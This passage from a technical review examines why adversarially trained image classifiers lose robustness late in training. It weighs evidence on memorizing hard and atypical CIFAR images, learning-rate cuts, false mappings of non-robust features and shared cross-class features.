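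Liu and colleagues also measured the size of the features in the network's second-to-last layer. Easy images produced much larger features at first, and the features for hard images largely caught up late in training. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the network extracting robust features from easy images first and then from hard ones. But the size of a feature does not show what it responds to, so the late growth could equally come from the network responding to details of single images.

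A separate group, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), observed the same order of events in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often a network misclassified them during training, and tracked the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest. When they cut the learning rate at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard images and to fall rapidly on the test images. Accuracy on the easy images did not change. In ordinary training, test accuracy fell only slightly after the cut. Larger perturbation budgets made both the rise on hard images and the fall on test images steeper.

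### Training on easy or hard images alone

Tracking groups of images within one training run cannot separate their effects, because all the groups share the same weights. Liu and colleagues therefore trained separate ResNet-18 networks on sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 per class, containing either the easiest images, a random selection, or the hardest. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

With the random images, PGD adversarial training showed the usual robust overfitting. With the easiest images, robust test error did not rise during training. With the hardest images, the network eventually fitted its training set, but its robustness on new images stayed close to chance. Training for up to 600 epochs, changing the learning rate and switching optimizers made no real difference, so poor training settings are unlikely to explain the pattern. It also held on SVHN with sets of 20,000 images,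 and on CIFAR-10 it became stronger as the perturbation budget increased from 2/255 to 6/255.

With clean training, which uses no attacks, a network trained on the hardest images still classified many new images correctly, and the gap between it and a network trained on easy images was much smaller than with PGD training. However, Liu and colleagues ranked the images separately for each kind of training, so the hardest images for clean training were not exactly the hardest ones under PGD.

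Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison and published the accuracies. All are percentages on the CIFAR-10 test images:

| Training images | Ordinary training, clean | PGD training, clean | PGD training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46 | 61.63 | 39.56 |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60 | 19.92 | 8.68 |

For ordinary training, the hard images were almost as useful as the easy ones, so they must contain patterns that carry over to new images, and most of their labels must be right. After PGD adversarial training on the same number of hard images, the network's robust accuracy was below 10%, which is what it would score by always giving the same answer. This may be because the useful patterns in these images are mostly non-robust features, which an attacker can reverse. Adversarial training would then leave the network little to fit except details of individual images.

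These experiments show that hard images alone are poor training data for robustness, but not that they do harm when a network also trains on easy ones. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, adding harder images to an easy training set still improved the result, provided that training stopped early.

### Two theorems about hard training data

Liu and colleagues also analysed the effect of difficulty mathematically, beginning with a linear classifier. Their model has two classes, and each example is its class centre plus random noise. The two centres lie on opposite sides of a midpoint, each at a distance *r* from it, along the true direction of difference between the classes. When *r* is small, the noise obscures this difference and the examples are hard to classify. The data include several levels of difficulty, each with its own *r*, and have many more dimensions than there are training examples.

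Adversarial training of this classifier converges to the boundary that leaves the widest margin to the nearest training points. Those nearest points are the hardest ones, and they alone determine the boundary. Suppose now that all the training examples come from one grade, with distance $r_l$, and that the test examples come from every grade *k*, with shares $p_k$. With high probability, the robust test error is

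$$R(r_l, \varepsilon) = \sum_k p_k\, \Phi\big(r_k\, g(r_l) - \varepsilon\big),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The function *g* measures how closely the learned direction matches the true one, with 1 for a perfect match, and it grows with $r_l$. Hard examples give a low *g*, because the classifier has to separate them partly by their individual noise.

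According to a corollary, the extra test error from training on hard examples grows with the attack budget ε. For test data of a single grade with *r* = 3, suppose an easy training set gives *g* = 0.9 and a hard one gives *g* = 0.5. Without an attack, the errors are 0.3% and 6.7%, a gap of about 6 points. With ε = 1, they are 4.5% and 30.9%, a gap of about 26 points.

In this model, however, adversarial training and ordinary training converge to the same boundary as long as the training data remain separable under attack. The gap widens only because the attack at test time exposes that boundary's flaws more severely. The theorem can explain why fitting noise reduces robust accuracy more than clean accuracy, but not why adversarial training would lead a network to memorize more. It also describes only the end of training, not the order in which the classifier fits its examples.

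The second theorem covers nonlinear models, including neural networks, through the Lipschitz constant, which is the greatest change in output that a model can produce per unit of change in its input. A model with a small constant cannot change its answer abruptly. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the constant for a model that has fitted its training data under attack, and the bound grows with

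$$\gamma = \sigma^2 + h^2 - C.$$

The first term, σ², measures how unpredictable the labels are given the images, and represents difficulty. *C* is the training loss under attack, and *h* is the least amount by which the output of such a well-fitted model varies within the perturbation budget. A model that fits two nearly identical images with opposite labels has to change its output over a short distance, which requires a large constant. The bound applies only when γ is at least zero, which happens only late in training, once *C* is small. It then rises as *C* falls further, and is higher for harder data and larger perturbation budgets.

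The labels of ambiguous and mislabelled images can reasonably be called unpredictable. That is less true of rare images with clear labels, so the theorem gives less reason to expect harm from fitting them.

Computing the Lipschitz constant of a large network exactly is not feasible, so Liu and colleagues estimated upper bounds for their ResNet-18 networks:

| Training images | Budget 2/255 | Budget 8/255 |
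|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 5.91 × 10⁴ | 14.54 × 10⁴ |
| 10,000 random | 28.98 × 10⁴ | 93.63 × 10⁴ |
| 10,000 hardest | 72.42 × 10⁴ | 567.24 × 10⁴ |

The estimate for hard images is about 12 times that for easy images at the smaller budget and 39 times at the larger one. For a network trained on the whole dataset, the estimate was close to that of the easy-image network early in training and approached that of the hard-image network later.

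The estimates change in the direction the theorem predicts, but they do not confirm it. The theorem gives a lower bound on the constant and the estimates are upper bounds, so the true values could lie anywhere between the two and could differ by far less than a factor of 39. The lower bound also shrinks as the number of parameters grows, and it is probably far below these estimates for a network with millions of parameters. The constant measures the steepest change anywhere, and a network can be steep in a few places and still be robust around most images.

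### Timing and cause

The network fits hard images during the same period in which it loses robustness on new ones, but this doesn't yet prove that fitting them causes the loss. The learning-rate cut changes how closely the network fits all training images, so it might produce both effects independently, and rival explanations of the decline give hard images no special role. The timing also doesn't match exactly, since in Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, robustness on new images improved sharply after the first cut before it declined.

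Changing the training data gives stronger evidence. Training on Liu and colleagues' easy subset did not produce robust overfitting, but easy images also resemble one another more than random ones do, and that similarity could explain the result. Lee and Chung instead built CIFAR-10 training sets by replacing up to 20% of the images that all their ResNet-18 networks had classified correctly with images that all of them had misclassified. As they replaced more images, PGD adversarial training overfitted more severely, and the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images widened. Each replacement also removed a useful image, so some of the loss in test accuracy may come from having fewer useful images rather than from fitting the hard ones.

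## Does fitting hard and atypical images make a network robust on new ones?

Adversarial training on hard images alone leaves a network with almost no robustness on new ones. In ordinary training, by contrast, some of the images that a network has to memorize are among the most useful ones it trains on.

### Memorizing rare images in ordinary training

Feldman's theory predicts that memorizing a rare image helps a network classify new images of the same rare kind. To test this, Feldman and Zhang measured the influence of each training image on each test image. Influence is like the memorization value, but measures how much more likely a network is to classify the test image correctly when the training image was in its training set.

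In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class in which the training image has a memorization value of at least 0.25 and an influence on the test image of at least 0.15. The pairs include 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those are paired with only one training image. Networks trained on the full dataset classified 72.14% of the 888 correctly, while networks trained without the paired training images classified 45.38% correctly. This drop accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points of accuracy lost on the whole test set, so these memorized images help mainly with a few similar new images.

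Part of the benefit comes from flaws in the dataset. When one image's influence on another is above 0.4, the two are almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the influences are below 0.4, and most of these are between unrelated photographs of similar-looking objects.

### Atypical images under attack

That study did not attack its networks. They may have recognized the second image of a pair by non-robust features it shares with the first, which an attacker could reverse. Xu and colleagues therefore studied the same kind of pairs in PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-100. They counted a test image as atypical if an atypical training image had an influence above 0.15 on it, and they took all the values from ordinary training.

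Both networks reached about 100% clean accuracy on the atypical training images. Robust accuracy on these images was about 80% for the ResNet18 and close to 100% for the larger WideResNet28-10. On the atypical test images, clean accuracy rose slowly to about 40%, while robust accuracy stayed near 10% from the early epochs onward.

A separate ResNet18 run gives exact figures for two moments in training, one soon after the first cut in the learning rate and the other near the end. Typical test images are those that ordinary networks usually get right without help from any atypical training image. All figures are percentages:

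| Moment in training | Typical, clean | Typical, robust | Atypical, clean | Atypical, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest robust accuracy | 90.6 | 59.0 | 29.5 | 7.7 |
| Highest clean accuracy | 88.3 | 51.0 | 40.1 | 8.3 |

Between the two moments, the network learned to recognize another 10.6% of the atypical test images, but its robust accuracy on them rose by only 0.6 points. TRADES and two other variants of adversarial training reached at most 10.9% robust accuracy on these images.

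The low robust accuracy on these test images is unsurprising. An ordinary network tends to get them wrong unless it has trained on one particular image, so they probably lie close to a boundary between classes. Robust accuracy also hardly rises as the network fits the matching training images, which is stronger evidence that fitting them doesn't help. But robust accuracy on typical images fell by eight points over the same period, so fitting the atypical images may have helped just enough to offset a general decline. Comparing networks trained with and without atypical images could settle this. Xu and colleagues trained such networks but report their accuracy only on typical test images.

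They attribute the result to a shortage of data. Earlier theoretical work had found that a network needs many more examples to become robust than to become accurate, and a rare subgroup may supply only one or two. Something similar happens with whole classes. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports that when some classes have far fewer images than others, adversarial training improves robustness mainly on the large classes. A network trained on a balanced dataset was more robust on the rare classes than one trained on the full, unbalanced dataset. Robustness on a class therefore depends on the other images in the training set as well as on the number of images in that class.

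Xu and colleagues suggest that failure on atypical images could be an important reason why adversarially trained networks have low robust accuracy overall. The direct effect is probably small. About 40% of the training images are atypical, but Feldman and Zhang, using a slightly stricter threshold, linked fewer than a tenth of the test images to a memorized training image. To have a large effect, atypical images would also have to lower robust accuracy on other images.

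### Harm to typical images

Xu and colleagues looked for such damage by training networks on all the typical CIFAR-100 images (those with memorization values below 0.02) plus none, 20% or all of the atypical ones. At the end of adversarial training, a ResNet18 trained without atypical images had 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images. With all the atypical images included, it had 85% and 44%. Ordinary training showed no such loss, and on CIFAR-100 the atypical images slightly raised accuracy on typical ones. Under adversarial training, atypical images also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, where they make up just over 10% of the images, but by less.

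One of the atypical images is a plate that looks a lot like an apple. To fit it, an adversarially trained network has to classify every allowed alteration of the picture as a plate. If it does this using visible features that apples share, it will start to misclassify some apples as plates. An ordinary network can instead use a faint non-robust pattern that distinguishes this one picture, without changing how it classifies apples. This hypothesis would explain why the harm appears only in adversarial training, and it doesn't depend on wrong labels, which are rare in CIFAR-100.

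As a check, Xu and colleagues measured the average distance between typical images of different classes in the network's feature space. It fell from 0.66 when training left out atypical images to 0.59 when it included all of them. The formula printed in the paper is for similarity, which would mean the classes had moved apart. That is probably a mistake, since the measure rises throughout ordinary training, as a distance between classes should.

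They also gave less weight to atypical images that the network confidently assigned to a wrong class, and added a loss term that keeps the classes apart. A ResNet18 trained this way had a robust accuracy of 27.4%, the same as PGD adversarial training at its best point in training, and its clean accuracy was 2.4 points higher. On the WideResNet28-10, robust accuracy rose from 24.7% to as much as 28.5%. Because they made both changes at once, the gain can't be credited to the lower weight on atypical images alone.

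The harm from atypical images seems to depend on how long training continues. In the run shown in the table, the network trained on the full dataset, including every atypical image, and still reached 59.0% robust accuracy on typical test images. The network trained without atypical images ended at 52%, but the two runs used different schedules, so the comparison is rough. Evidently, atypical images do not stop a network from becoming robust on typical ones, and most of the damage comes later, when the network fits the atypical images closely.

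Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, attacked CIFAR-10 test images and measured how much the outputs of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 changed. The outputs changed less when the attack succeeded than when it failed, whereas the reverse was true with ordinary training. Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training makes the network learn hard cases too thoroughly, so the outputs around them are stable but the boundary stays in the wrong place. A simpler explanation is that an image near a boundary needs only a small change in output to cross it, while the output for an image far from one can change a lot and remain correct. The finding does show that a network's outputs can be stable around an image it misclassifies.

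### Leaving hard images out

Lee and colleagues tested more directly whether networks memorize hard images. They used PGD adversarial training to train one network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and another without the 5,000 that ranked hardest. The first network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on those 5,000 images, and the second scored about 0%. A network trained without the 5,000 easiest images still withstood attacks on many of them.

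They conclude that adversarial training fits hard images only by memorizing them. The 0% figure is weak support for this, because they chose images that a network kept getting wrong even while it was training on them. A network that has never seen those images is bound to do badly on them. The 100% figure is more informative, since it shows that the network eventually fits these images even though training on the rest of the dataset doesn't help it classify them.

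Leaving out 5,000 images together is also a harsher test than Feldman's definition, which removes one image at a time. Training on one hard image might help the network with another of the same unusual kind, and this experiment removes both. The experiment also can't separate atypical images that are useless for learning from rare ones that help with new images. Suppose that only one training image shows a bird from below, with a clear outline. A network might withstand attacks on that image only after training on it, yet what it learned could still help with the next such bird. Testing for this requires new images that resemble the ones left out. The atypical test images in CIFAR-100 come closer to meeting that requirement, and the robustness benefit on them was close to zero.

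An experiment with random labels avoids the problem of selection, because it measures accuracy on the ordinary test set. Lee and colleagues either gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels or removed them. These are the test accuracies at the end of training, in percent, with robust accuracy measured by Adaptive Auto Attack, which is stronger than PGD:

| The 5,000 hardest images | PGD training, clean | PGD training, robust | TRADES, clean | TRADES, robust |
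|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 86.82 | 46.07 | 84.83 | 46.69 |
| Random labels | 82.31 | 45.67 | 82.11 | 46.15 |
| Removed | 85.99 | 48.81 | 84.71 | 48.78 |

With PGD adversarial training, giving the hard images their true labels instead of random ones raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points but robust accuracy by only 0.4. The network therefore learned something useful from the hard images, but it barely helped under attack. By contrast, random labels on the 5,000 easiest images lowered robust accuracy throughout training. These results are better evidence than the leave-out test that fitting hard images does little for robustness on new ones.

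Training on only the 10,000 hardest images supports the same conclusion, giving 8.68% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. That this is below chance has no special meaning, since an attack can reduce the accuracy of a non-robust network to zero. At smaller budgets, robust accuracy was 9.04% (4/255) and 22.54% (2/255), compared with 51.51% and 62.00% for networks trained on the easiest images. Training on hard images can therefore give a network some resistance to a weak attack, which suggests that these images contain some robust features.

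### A model with a memorization feature

Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical account, in two parts. The first explains why attacks make hard images harder. In a simple linear classifier, a correctly classified example's influence on the weights is roughly proportional to the probability the classifier gives to the wrong class. For a hard example at distance 1 from the boundary and an easy one at distance 4, these probabilities are 0.27 and 0.02, a gap of 0.25. An attack that moves both examples one unit closer to the boundary raises the probabilities to 0.50 and 0.05, and the gap grows to 0.45. Lee and colleagues prove that the gap always grows if the attack moves examples by less than the average of the two distances. Consistent with this, measurements on CIFAR-10 showed that as the attack budget increased, the average error on hard images rose sharply while the error on easy ones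 barely changed.

A stronger pull does not tell us what the network learns from these images. The second part of the theory addresses this with a model in which each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1 and three kinds of feature. Each feature that is present follows a normal distribution with a variance of one and the mean shown here:

| Feature | Normal example | Hard example, in training | Hard example, new |
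|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | *ηy* | absent | absent |
| Non-robust (many) | *βηy* | *βηy* | *βηy* |
| Memorization | absent | *ηy* | *βηy* |

The constant β is between 0 and 1, and the attacker's budget ε is between βη and η, so the attacker can reverse a feature with a mean of βη but not one with a mean of η. The memorization feature is robust in the hard examples that the classifier trains on but not in new ones.

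The classifier adds up the features, each multiplied by a weight, together with a constant *b*, and answers with the sign of the total. Adversarial training gives the non-robust features no weight. With *m* normal and *n* hard training examples, the other two weights are

$$w_{\text{robust}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}, \qquad w_{\text{mem}} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}.$$

Training on more hard examples therefore shifts weight from the robust feature to the memorization feature. According to the first theorem, this lowers both clean and robust accuracy on new normal examples. According to the second, it raises clean accuracy on new hard examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. When normal examples make up a large enough majority, overall clean accuracy rises and overall robust accuracy falls.

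Much of this follows from the model's assumptions. A feature that withstands attacks in training but not on new images amounts to memorization, and the model gives hard examples no other feature that adversarial training could use. The model also doesn't cover the plate that looks like an apple, which has robust features that point to the wrong class.

The proofs of the theorems also assume that the constant *b* is not zero, although the two classes are mirror images of each other and the training problem that produces the weights doesn't include *b*. If *b* is zero, only the sign of a single feature matters, and none of the accuracies change as hard examples are added to a mixed training set. With η = 2 and *b* = 1, clean accuracy on normal examples falls from 92.0% without hard examples to 86.0% when half the training set is hard. With the same η and *b* = 0, it is 97.7% in both cases.

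The model also assumes that the attacker cannot change a feature that is absent. If the attacker could move the memorization feature of normal examples by ε, as with any other feature, adversarial training would ignore that feature unless hard examples made up more than ε/η of the training set. The model shows clearly what memorization could do, but it gives little independent reason to believe that this happens in real networks.

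### When does removing hard images help?

The theorems predict that a network should become more robust if it trains without hard images. Lee and colleagues tested this by removing 10,000 images, a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set. These are the resulting test accuracies in percent, again under Adaptive Auto Attack:

| Removed | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |
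| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |

Removing a fifth of the training data would normally hurt, so a gain of 1.56 points in robust accuracy is notable. The loss of 2.49 points in clean accuracy fits the random-label experiment, where hard images helped mainly when there was no attack.

In another test, Lee and colleagues trained a network on the 10,000 hardest images and 10,000 random ones. After cutting the learning rate, they continued with all the images, only the hard ones, or only the random ones. Robust test accuracy fell in the two runs that kept the hard images and rose in the one that dropped them. This shows that removing hard images can improve robustness even after the network has trained on them.

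The benefit has limits. When they varied the share of images removed from 0% to 35%, robust accuracy improved up to about 20% and declined beyond that. The gain was also smaller at smaller perturbation budgets. With 10% of images removed, it depended on the dataset and on the attack used for testing:

| Dataset | PGD attack, all images | PGD attack, pruned | Adaptive Auto Attack, all images | Adaptive Auto Attack, pruned |
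|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.44 | 56.18 | 51.80 | 52.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.82 | 31.64 | 27.36 | 28.05 |
| SVHN | 52.88 | 55.52 | 35.20 | 40.87 |
| STL-10 | 36.49 | 35.27 | 33.12 | 33.15 |

Under the PGD attack, pruning slightly lowered robust accuracy on three of the four datasets. Under the stronger attack, which is a better guide to real robustness, pruning never lowered it. But the gains outside SVHN were below one point, small enough for chance differences between training runs to matter.

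Some of the benefit of removing hard images may come from having fewer images of easily confused animals, rather than from avoiding the memorization of particular pictures. Hard images in CIFAR-10 come disproportionately from five classes (birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs), so removing them changes the balance between classes. With TRADES, removing the hardest 10% overall raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%, while removing the hardest 10% of each class raised it only to 54.22%. With three other measures of difficulty, removing the same share of each class gave no gain.

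Hard images also stop hurting robustness when there is much more training data. Maroto and Frossard (2024), in *PUMA*, added a million artificially generated images to CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES. Removing the 12% of images that a similar network had misclassified at every epoch changed robust accuracy from 58.57% to 58.40%, a difference within the variation between runs, and lowered clean accuracy from 87.87% to 86.05%. Removing hard images did improve robustness early in training, but the advantage disappeared after 100 to 150 epochs, as the network trained on more of the generated images.

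Maroto and Frossard explain this with a simple linear classifier. Examples close to the boundary carry the most information about where it lies, but a classifier trained on only a few of them will overfit to their peculiarities. This agrees with the view that atypical images do little for robustness because each kind is scarce. With the larger dataset, the network also trained on each generated image only about 14 times over 400 epochs, so it had less opportunity to memorize any one of them.

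## What does a network learn when it memorizes an adversarial example?

Fitting hard images does little for robustness on new ones, but that alone does not explain why robustness on new images falls late in training, because a network could memorize an unusual image without getting worse at anything else. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, propose that memorizing an adversarial example does harm by teaching the network something false about another class, an error that an attacker can exploit on new images.

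### A contest between trainer and attacker

Ordinary training can also memorize random labels but hardly overfits, so Wang and colleagues look for the cause of overfitting in what adversarial training adds. They treat adversarial training as a contest between a trainer that updates the weights and an attacker that alters the images.

While the learning rate is high, the attack and the training stay in balance. The attack adds non-robust features of a wrong class to the training images. The network classifies some of these images correctly by using robust features, but its updates are too coarse to fit the rest. Lowering the learning rate breaks this balance, because smaller updates let the network bend its class boundaries around individual images and fit the features that the attack added.

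Take cats and dogs as an example:

1. Before the cut, the attacker alters a training image of a cat so that it carries faint dog features, and the network classifies it as "dog".
2. After the cut, the network learns to classify the altered image as "cat". Some dog features now count as evidence for "cat".
3. An attacker then targets a new image of a dog. Earlier, it would have had to add features of cats or of some other class. Now it can strengthen the dog features that count towards "cat", which are easy to find because the picture already shows a dog.

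Wang and colleagues call this a false mapping of non-robust features. To define it, they consider all the features that a network can robustly fit on its training images in a given training setting *t*:

$$\mathcal{H}_t = \Big\{ f \text{ attainable in setting } t : \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\inf_{x' \in S(x)} y \cdot f(x')\Big] > 0 \Big\}$$

The network has falsely memorized a non-robust feature if the feature is in this set after the learning-rate cut but not before. Such a feature withstands attacks on the training images but fails under attacks on new ones, like the memorization feature in Lee and colleagues' model. Their feature occurs only in hard examples, but a dog feature occurs in ordinary images of dogs, so falsely memorizing it leaves many new images vulnerable to attack.

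The false mapping must involve only some dog features, or affect predictions only when an attack strengthens them. Otherwise the network would misclassify dogs without any attack, but clean accuracy on new images usually rises slightly during robust overfitting.

### Evidence that false mappings can form

A network trained in the ordinary way on adversarial examples can learn a mapping from images to labels that fails on clean images. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) attacked an ordinary network once to alter the whole CIFAR-10 training set, with a budget of 8/255. They then trained new networks on the altered images with their original labels. A ResNet-18 fitted 99.99% of the altered images but classified only 6.25% of clean test images correctly, worse than guessing. Training on images with random noise of the same budget gave a clean test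 accuracy of 90.52%.

When Fowl and colleagues labelled each adversarial image with the class that the attacked network had assigned to it, a network trained on these images reached 75.69% test accuracy. In another version, they pushed all the images in a class towards the same wrong class. A network trained on dog images with added cat features, still labelled "dog", then classified clean images of cats as dogs.

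Adversarial training on the altered images largely prevented this effect, reaching 83.01% clean accuracy. Each original image lies within the perturbation budget of its altered version, so adversarial training pushes the network to classify the original correctly. Fowl and colleagues' result therefore shows that a network can learn a false mapping, but not that adversarial training produces one.

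Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks during adversarial training add features of the wrong class. They attacked the training images using the network from epoch 60, kept the images it misclassified, and gave them the wrong labels it had assigned. They then continued with ordinary training on these images. The network scored over 55% on clean test images, but only about 10% when the training images had random labels instead. The altered images therefore carry information about the wrong class. However, the attack had a budget of 16/255, twice the usual size, so it may have added some robust features as well.

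*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) suggests that this account is incomplete, because some adversarial examples may not directly use non-robust features. If an attack makes a network mistake a cat for a dog without adding features typical of dogs, memorizing the result teaches the network nothing false about dogs. Wang and colleagues' check shows that many adversarial examples do contain features of the wrong class, but it does not show what share do.

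### Changing the learning rate

The contest account predicts that robustness on new images will hold steady if the learning rate stays high. Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, and up to 1,000 epochs of PGD adversarial training. With the learning rate fixed at 0.1, robust accuracy stayed roughly level on both training and test images. Cutting the rate led to robust overfitting, whichever epoch they chose. When they varied the size of the cut at epoch 100, from none to a factor of 20, larger cuts produced a steeper decline in robust test accuracy. As Rice and colleagues also found, lowering the rate gradually did not prevent the decline, which became severe after about epoch 130.

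An earlier method appeared to avoid robust overfitting on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) traced this to the learning-rate schedule in the method's official code, which differed from the published one. The published schedule cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 60 and 70, but the code cut it tenfold in every epoch after the 60th. With the published schedule, robustness declined as usual. The code's schedule would bring the learning rate close to zero within a few epochs, so the network probably stopped changing before it could overfit.

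These experiments are good evidence that a lower learning rate brings on the decline, but they do not single out false mappings as the reason. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, explain the same timing without any planted features. Their explanation uses the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in some direction. In their analysis, training is stable only where the curvature λ satisfies

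$$0 < \lambda < \frac{2(1+\kappa)}{\eta},$$

where η is the learning rate and κ is the momentum, set to 0.9. The upper limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. Each cut lets the network move into more sharply curved regions, and Xu and Zhang argue that it has to do so to reach a low adversarial loss.

They also derive an upper bound on the adversarial loss on new images. One term is half the sum of λσ² over all directions, where λ is the curvature in each direction and σ² measures how much the weights fluctuate in it. Cutting the learning rate immediately shrinks the fluctuations, so this term drops. Between epochs 100 and 150, the largest curvatures grow about fourfold while the gradient noise doubles, and the term rises again.

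This matches the curve for robust test error, which falls sharply after the first cut and then climbs. Wang and colleagues' account covers only the climb. But Xu and Zhang's evidence, a bound and estimates for at most 20 directions, shows only that curvature and test error move together, not that one causes the other. Curvature also does not reveal what the network has learned, and false mappings could be one reason the loss becomes so sharply curved.

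### What the network fits after the cut

Wang and colleagues next tested whether the network memorizes the features that earlier attacks had added. They attacked the training images using the network from epoch 60, again with a budget of 16/255, and kept the images it misclassified. They gave these adversarial examples to networks from epoch 150 or later, which classified most of them correctly if the learning rate had been cut, but fewer than 25% if it had not.

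Almost any explanation based on memorization predicts this result. After the cut, a network fits its training images more closely, so it could classify an old adversarial example correctly by recognizing other details of the same picture, without having attached the planted dog features to the label "cat".

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues planted features in the training images and continued adversarial training for ten epochs from epoch 100. Larger planted changes made the network less robust on new images. The effect was much weaker without a learning-rate cut. They also trained on images with random noise of the same size, to separate the effect of the features from that of changing the images at all.

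They changed each image to lower the network's loss on it, whereas an attack raises the loss. A cat image therefore gained more cat features, not dog features. The experiment shows that fitting such features can reduce robustness, but it does not test whether the network learns to associate features with the wrong class. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) reports a similar effect. Perturbing the training data made an adversarially trained network rely more on non-robust features, which raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy.

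It is also unclear whether the planted features were all non-robust. Wang and colleagues limited the changes to 4/255, which an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can undo. However, *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) found that adversarial training discarded planted features taken from an ordinary network, while those taken from an adversarially trained network lowered robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30%. The paper concludes that only robust features can mislead adversarial training, which is hard to reconcile with an account in which non-robust features cause the damage.

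### Errors on new images

One of the more distinctive predictions of the cat-and-dog mechanism is that an attack on a new image no longer has to add cat features to make the network classify a dog as a cat. Wang and colleagues attacked test images using networks from after the cut, then gave the successfully altered images to the network from epoch 60. The further robust overfitting had progressed in the later network, the fewer of these images the epoch-60 network assigned to the same wrong class. Attacks made with later networks evidently contained less of what the epoch-60 network recognized as that class.

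This fits the false-mapping account, but it would also happen if the later network had developed its own quirks, because an attack that exploits those quirks would not work on the earlier network either. The test detects only a lack of cat features. The mechanism also predicts that the attack adds dog features, which Wang and colleagues did not measure here.

Their most specific test compared pairs of classes. If the network often mistook attacked cats for dogs in training before the cut, it should memorize many cat images with dog features afterwards. Attacks on new dog images should then more often make the network classify them as cats. For each pair of classes, Wang and colleagues compared the rate of the first error in training with the later increase in the reverse error on test images. The correlation between the two grew steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero when there was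 no cut.

Errors in the two directions between pairs of classes also became more equal. Wang and colleagues arranged the test errors in a table *A* of true against predicted classes and measured its asymmetry by the spectral norm of *A* − *A*ᵀ, which is zero if every pair of classes has equal errors both ways. The norm fell from at least 350 before the cut to at most 150 after epoch 200. Gradual schedules gave the same pattern in both tests.

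Simple explanations based on forgetting or noise don't predict that errors should grow in the reverse direction, so these results support false mapping more than the others do. But the loss of an earlier bias could also explain them. Before the cut, the network was biased towards some classes, and its pattern of errors was nearly the same on training and test images. Suppose it tended to answer "dog" whenever a picture was unclear. If closer fitting removed that bias, it would mistake fewer cats for dogs and more dogs for cats. That would produce both the correlation and the symmetry without any false mapping.

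### Why the decline peaks at moderate attack strength

Wang and colleagues also varied the attack budget used in training from 0 to 20/255. Robust overfitting grew more severe as the budget rose to about 10/255, then became less severe. They argue that a weak attack adds few non-robust features, so memorizing them does little damage, while a very strong attack adds features that the network cannot fit even at a low learning rate. They use the same reasoning to design a remedy, ReBAT, which limits the network's ability to fit such features after the learning rate is cut.

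*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) explains the inverted U differently. Some robust features, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, belong to several classes. These features help the network rule out classes that lack them, but they also raise its score for any wrong class that shares them. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on shared features, which makes it less robust on new images.

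To measure this, the researchers calculated how much each of the network's features contributes to each class under attack. They compared these contributions for every pair of classes and added up the positive similarities to get a score for shared features. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Training budget | Shared-feature score, best epoch | Shared-feature score, end | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, end |
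|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

At larger budgets, the network learns fewer shared features, so it has fewer to lose. The fall in robust accuracy shrinks from 5.3 to 3.2 percentage points, but relative to the best accuracy the losses are similar, at about 11%, 12% and 10%. The downward side of the inverted U may therefore occur partly because these networks have less robustness to lose, so it is weak evidence for either account.

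The paired class errors may help distinguish memorization of training images from the loss of shared features. Features shared by cats and dogs distinguish both animals from frogs or trucks, so losing them should mainly make the network confuse cats and dogs with other classes. It doesn't obviously explain why more dogs would be classified as cats. But both processes could occur together, and in the 2025 paper's account, memorization should accompany the loss of shared features.

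### Memorizing noise instead

A network might also fit a difficult cat image through details unrelated to dogs or any other class. Lee and Chung analyse this possibility in a small two-layer network with two classes. Each example has one patch with a useful signal and several patches of random noise. A few training examples have a kind of signal that the network cannot represent, so it can lower its loss on them only by fitting their noise.

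They prove that this happens when the network learns from a "teacher", another robust network that gives confident answers on those examples. The memorized noise eventually overpowers the signal the network learned from the other examples, and it stops being robust on new ones. During training, the attacker can alter only the signal patch, not the noise, so in this model memorization can destroy robustness even if the attacker plants no features for the network to memorize.

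Lee and Chung also reconstructed images from the internal features of a ResNet-18. The reconstructions showed recognizable objects for training images that networks consistently learned to classify under attack, but noise or distorted shapes for those that networks consistently failed on. This suggests that the network had not found robust features of the right class in the difficult images, but does not show which details the network uses if it later memorizes them.

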